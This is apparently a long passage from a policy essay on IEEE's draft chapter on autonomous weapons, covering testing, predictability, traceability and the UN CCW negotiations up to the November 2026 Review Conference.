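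Investigators trace the fragments to the brigade by their markings. The login records show that the commander's and the operator's keys were both in the console, but they do not prove who was holding them. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to tie a command to a particular person. The stored authorisation gives the target type, the area and the time limit. Its hash matches the copy that outside inspectors hold, so nobody altered the authorisation afterwards.

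The data recorder is more of a problem. A drone that fires a missile and flies home brings its recorder back, but a loitering munition destroys its own. Investigators have only what it transmitted before impact, and jamming could leave them with nothing. If the link held, the data would show a weapon working exactly as designed, with a strong match to the radar's signal and a query from the operator at 14:30 that returned "radar, high confidence".

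The records therefore rule out a malfunction and an unauthorised launch, but they contain no decision to attack the pumping station, because nobody made one. They also cannot establish whether the operator understood the answer, or whether it was reasonable to send this weapon into a square with a pumping station in it. To find out who was at fault, investigators need older documents that show whether the procurer asked for resistance to decoys, whether the acceptance body tested for it, and whether anyone had warned the commander that the enemy used decoys. An audit trail that starts at the console would not cover the procurer's decisions. The ICRC lists spoofing and deception among the reasons why these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, so a procurer would struggle to call the decoy unforeseeable.

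### Predictability and testing

In 2016 the committee asked engineers to strive for predictability and wanted a well-informed person in the loop to make up for what engineers could not predict. The 2017 draft is more specific. Designers should state how confident they are in a weapon's behaviour, and in which contexts, and should not build intrinsically unpredictable systems. Swarms need limits, and a system that has learned its behaviour must be able to explain its decisions.

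A stated confidence has to come from tests. Suppose a weapon passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

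Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. A weapon that fails on average once in 100 uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses. The 1% limit also applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the tester divides the 300 trials equally among six environments, the limit for each environment is about 6%, because each gets only 50 trials. Three hundred flights over the same desert range, with the same decoys in the same places, are also not independent. In the invented case, a perfect record in the desert would not have helped the people at the pumping station.

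Taken literally, the 2017 rule against intrinsic unpredictability would forbid every weapon. The 2016 draft observed that nobody can accurately model how an adversary will adapt, which makes every weapon's behaviour in battle unpredictable to some degree. The test in the executive summary, that weapons should be predictable "to their operators", is more workable. A missile that weaves at random to avoid interception can pass this test if the operator knows where it will land.

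Swarms are harder to predict, because testing one machine reveals little about how a group will behave. If each of ten drones can be in any of four states, the group has more than a million possible combinations of states. The ICRC argues that people can predict a complex swarm's performance only as a probability distribution, and doubts that a commander could anticipate its effects well enough to direct it lawfully. That doubt may be right, but probability alone can't justify it, since artillery shells also scatter around their target. Gunners have measured that scatter under known conditions, but nobody can do the same for a swarm whose members react to each other and to the enemy unless its designers limit its size, its area or the ways its members can interact.

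### Could learning systems meet the rules?

Whether a weapon that uses machine learning can meet the rule on stated confidence depends mostly on when the learning stops. A contractor can train an image recogniser, freeze it, and test the frozen version like any other software. That version could reasonably meet the rule for a narrow task such as recognising warships in open sea. A weapon that keeps learning after launch could not, because the version that strikes is no longer the one that passed the tests. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. It is most concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, so that the weapon applies force in ways its user did not foresee.

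Freezing the software doesn't make it explainable. The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because the user then cannot direct it at a specific military objective. It wants a treaty to ban such weapons. The argument goes too far if it covers every weapon with an opaque component, since people can often predict how a well-tested machine will behave without knowing how it works inside. It is more persuasive for weapons used in cluttered places, where tests cover a small share of what the weapon will meet. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them would have passed any number of winter trials, and during those trials only an explanation of its decisions would have exposed the fault.

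An explanation helps only if it reports the actual grounds for the system's output. In the invented case, the operator saw "Radar, high confidence", which gave the output but not the grounds for it. If the system had reported "Signal matches, no vehicle visible", four people might have lived. The 2017 rule is most useful if engineers read it as requiring explanations like the second, which an operator can check against other information in the time available.

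### Public comments

Reyes Jiménez-Segovia, a doctoral researcher on the law of autonomous weapons in Seville, noticed that the glossary still used the US directive's definition of autonomous weapons systems, although the committee had chosen the Red Cross definition for the chapter. Her comment, published in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, asked for the Red Cross definition in both places and for international sources in preference to national law throughout. The two definitions are worded similarly, but the US directive excludes mines and defines selecting a target as the determination to engage it. Gubrud and Altmann had complained that this definition of selecting leaves unclear whether an operator must pick out the target on a screen or can just say "Go". An engineer who used the glossary could therefore have worked to a different standard from one who read the chapter.

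Ozlem Ulgen, a legal scholar at Birmingham City University, also proposed changes to the chapter. She wanted it to cover systems "capable of" causing physical harm as well as those designed to, because a maker could deny having designed a system to cause harm. The change would close that loophole, but it would also bring in delivery drones and most cars. She also asked the chapter to separate "automated" weapons, which follow pre-programmed actions, from "autonomous" ones. That would have reopened the question of whether an automated weapon such as a mine counts as autonomous, which the Red Cross definition avoids.

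Ulgen also preferred "human control" or "human involvement" to "meaningful human control" because she considered them less ambiguous and less contested. They are less contested largely because they set a weaker requirement, which is why Article 36 had added "meaningful" in 2013. Her proposal to link the kind of control to the weapon's autonomy in its critical functions would have restored some of what the adjective added. Her most useful comment was that the committee should specify which laws and principles apply, since an engineer can't test whether a weapon conforms to "the law" but can test a specific requirement, such as whether it can distinguish a radar from a pumping station.

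The Faith and Science Forum, a group in Ontario, asked for a reliable means of shutdown, or even a "kill switch", and suggested two pages of the weapons chapter among the places to add it. The ICRC now asks for something similar, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. A stop command would have done little to help the workers at the pumping station, because the operator had no reason to send it. The forum also pointed out that the weapons chapter covers who may give a machine orders, but the rest of the report barely mentions this. It wanted the idea extended to other machines, such as domestic robots, which should give a child less authority than an adult and a stranger none.

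## Omission in 2019 and later work at IEEE and the UN

The First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) has eleven chapters, none of them about weapons. In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked three committees whose chapters it could not include "for timing reasons". These were the committees on weapons, extended reality (virtual-reality headsets and similar technology) and the safety of advanced AI. Their chapters could still appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or other IEEE publications once they had completed review and IEEE had accepted them.

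IEEE gave no other reason there. The chapter on extended reality was also missing, and controversy is unlikely to explain that omission. Controversy could still have delayed acceptance of the weapons chapter, since IEEE has members in the defence industry and a disputed chapter will probably spend longer in review. The weapons committee was still at work in 2019, but it does not appear to have published a revised chapter.

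The First Edition's executive summary addresses some of the same issues without mentioning weapons. It calls on governments and industry to identify "the types of decisions and operations that should never be delegated" to machines, and to adopt rules that ensure effective human control over those decisions. Killing a person is an obvious candidate. The weapons committee had in effect proposed it in 2016, when it wrote that nobody should design an autonomous weapon to attack people, but the summary does not include that proposal.

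One of the First Edition's general principles is stricter than the chapter's rules on records. Under that principle, the basis of any particular decision by an autonomous system should "always be discoverable". A loitering munition that destroys its own data recorder on impact would often not meet this standard.

### Reports, codes and standards

In 2021, IEEE's standards association returned to the subject with *Ethical and Technical Challenges in the Development, Use, and Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by Bloch, Conn, Garcia and colleagues. The report discusses problems including effective human control, testing, procurement and use outside the military. Its seven authors included Heather Roff, who had sat on the 2016 weapons committee, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who had chaired the GGE's first session. The report continues some of the omitted chapter's work but does not replace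 it. The committee had written that engineers should not build some of these weapons at all, while the 2021 report concentrated on the difficulties of building and governing them well.

In 2024 a research group at the standards association published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in Defense Applications*. It follows the decisions people make about a system from the earliest planning to its use. Its idea of control differs from that of the 2016 draft, which required control over individual attacks. In the 2024 framework, many people share control, and most of them act long before any attack.

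An army that followed that approach and documented its decisions at every stage would have the records investigators needed in the invented case of the pumping station, showing what the procurer had asked for and what the acceptance body had tested. But everyone in the chain could still make a reasonable decision without anyone having judged the strike that killed four workers. Neither publication is an IEEE standard.

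The committee also wanted professional codes to cover what members build. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, came closest to this in its 2018 code. Under that code, those responsible for a system intended to cause harm must ensure that the harm is ethically justified and minimise it. Members should also frequently reassess a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, or not deploy it. The first rule plainly applies to weapons, though the code does not single them out.

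ACM published a case study on weapons to go with the code. In it, a fictional defence contractor makes robots for armies and police, and protesters keep damaging the robots. The company adds automated responses such as tear gas, and several governments then secretly ask for lethal ones. The case resembles the concern about police forces in the 2017 draft, and it shows how a company can arrive at an autonomous weapon through a series of product upgrades.

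IEEE's own code of ethics changed less. The 2020 version asks members to strive to comply with "ethical design" practices and to help society understand intelligent systems. It does not mention weapons, and an engineer who wants to refuse work on a targeting project could cite little in it to an employer beyond the general duty to protect the public.

Two IEEE standards cover parts of the chapter's technical advice. IEEE 7001 sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design. Neither is specific to weapons, and both are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. A defence ministry could write them into a contract to get a weapon that responds to its operator's queries and fails safely, but the standards would not help the ministry decide whether to buy the weapon.

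### The GGE's drafts, 2018 to early 2026

The GGE agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's member states endorsed them that November. Several resemble the chapter's advice. Under these, states should review new weapons, assess risks during design and testing, protect the weapons against hacking, and consider whether terrorists might acquire them. But the principles are not binding, and the one added in 2019 allows human-machine interaction to "take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could satisfy it with an operator who approves each shot or with an official who approved the target profile years earlier.

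The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that states gave the group further work at their review conference of 13–17 December 2021. In 2023 they asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed opponents of a treaty to help draft text that might become one.

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group for the next three years, through 30 days of formal meetings. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as discussions continued. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

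A year later the draft also covered production. Under the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, apart from the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. Governments can enforce such a rule against manufacturers through national law, so it could stop an engineer willing to build these weapons more effectively than a professional code can.

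According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, the chair in this period restored the word "identify" to a definition that had covered systems able to "select and engage" targets. Some participants feared that this would narrow the definition. A maker could then argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if a person identifies the target. The chair added a paragraph to address the concern. The Red Cross definition in the 2017 IEEE draft avoids this problem because it names only selecting and attacking.

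He also moved the passage on human judgement and control from the obligations that already exist under IHL to the obligations specific to these weapons. The move suggested a new duty, which some states did not accept. In early September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing IHL, and that they do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is reasonable, since hardly anyone expects a person to steer a missile all the way to its target. But if the first point is right, the passage does not require designers to build anything that the law did not already require.

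### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but much of the detail that would have mattered to engineers was cut on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Washington Post* and on Human Rights Watch, describes nearly 15 hours of closed-door revision by American and Russian diplomats. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. They also removed references to explainability, traceability, and the design and development of the weapons.

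The review of AI-identified targets would have affected more than autonomous weapons. Within 24 hours of the start of the war with Iran, American forces had picked out almost 1,000 targets with help from a chatbot made by Anthropic, according to an earlier *Post* report that IANS cites. A single reviewer working without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each. A team would have had longer, but with so many targets, a requirement for human review also needs to specify how thorough the review must be.

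In den Bosch gave a more favourable summary of the report when he presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he told delegates that the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and others to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The table compares the two IEEE drafts with the GGE's work on the points that matter most to a designer.

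| Subject | IEEE drafts | GGE drafts and final report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention (2017) | "Identify" restored beside "select and engage" in the drafts |
| Human control | Over individual attacks (2016); every AWS reliably under human control (2017) | Control and human judgement needed to comply with the law in armed conflict |
| Weapons against people | No AWS designed to attack people (2016) | Ban on attacking civilians in the December 2025 draft |
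| Predictability | Designers state how confident they are, and in which contexts (2017) | "Predictable" and "reliable" deleted; people must be able to understand the anticipated effects |
| Traceability | Audit trails, secure authorisation and data recorders | "Traceability" deleted; measures on accountability kept |

The largest difference concerns weapons used against people. The December 2025 rule adds little because the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. Under the rule, enemy soldiers remain lawful targets for autonomous weapons. The Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is close to what the IEEE committee wanted.

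The idea of predictability partly survives in the requirement to understand a weapon's effects, which resembles the test in IEEE's 2017 executive summary that weapons should behave as their operators expect. But a commander can understand that a weapon picks the wrong target one time in ten. The word "reliable" would have counted directly against such a weapon. Without it, a critic has to argue that the error rate makes the weapon indiscriminate, which is harder to establish.

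The wording on control is weaker than it looks. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended adding "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but Türkiye and the chair both spoke of "control and human judgement", which suggests that the drafters did not follow this advice. Read literally, that phrase would let software supply the control as long as a person had exercised judgement at some point.

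Human Rights Watch had also welcomed a draft phrase on "applicable international law, in particular IHL" because it covered human rights law. According to IANS, the final report narrowed the framework to IHL. Human rights law governs most of what police and private security do, so the report does not really address the 2017 IEEE draft's concern with them.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important part of ensuring compliance with the law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm. States that disagree about nearly everything else could all accept the phrase "human control" because each could decide what it meant. The IEEE committee had likewise made human control its main demand without defining it.

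Supporters of a treaty were disappointed with the report but still wanted to use it. Austria complained to the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar view. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leaders of the effort to start them.

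In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the new version had not appeared by late September, according to IANS.

### The General Assembly and the Review Conference

Supporters of new rules have done better in the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against it. A year later the vote was 166 to three. Russia voted against both times. By the end of October 2026, Stop Killer Robots had counted 163 states in support of a resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they don't require any state to stop building autonomous weapons.

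The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries favoured legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

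*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold is openly disappointed, and Lex International, which publishes his newsletter, campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

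At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

Løvold and most of the campaigners consider this a failure. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair, told reporters that it proved multilateral diplomacy could still deliver concrete results. The decision goes beyond earlier mandates because states are now supposed to produce an instrument, not only possible elements of one. But they have not agreed whether it will be binding or whether it will prohibit anything, and the states that removed those words in November can refuse them again in 2028.

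Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW after it had failed to ban either. Supporters could write stricter rules that way, perhaps restoring "predictable" and "traceable". Russia and the United States would probably not join, just as they stayed out of both of those treaties, but a ban can still affect companies that sell to the countries that do join.

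### Evidence of the chapter's influence

The chapter and the UN texts share several ideas, but the order of events suggests that the UN did not get them from the IEEE committee. "Meaningful human control" was part of the UN debate before the committee existed, and the definition in the 2017 draft came from the Red Cross, which itself takes part in the UN talks. On both points, the committee and the diplomats drew on the same sources.

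The documented links between the IEEE and UN work are through people. Roff worked on both the UN debate and the committee's draft, and Gill chaired the GGE before joining her on the IEEE report of 2021. They may well have carried ideas in either direction, but their careers do not show that the chapter itself changed anything.

A working paper or a national statement that cited the chapter would be better evidence. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five working papers for the GGE's 2026 sessions, from Egypt, the chair, the Human Flag Association, the Red Cross and Türkiye, but none from IEEE. In den Bosch said the rolling text came from states' proposals and the group's earlier work, and he thanked the UN, the Red Cross, civil society and academia for their contributions. He did not mention IEEE or its engineers.
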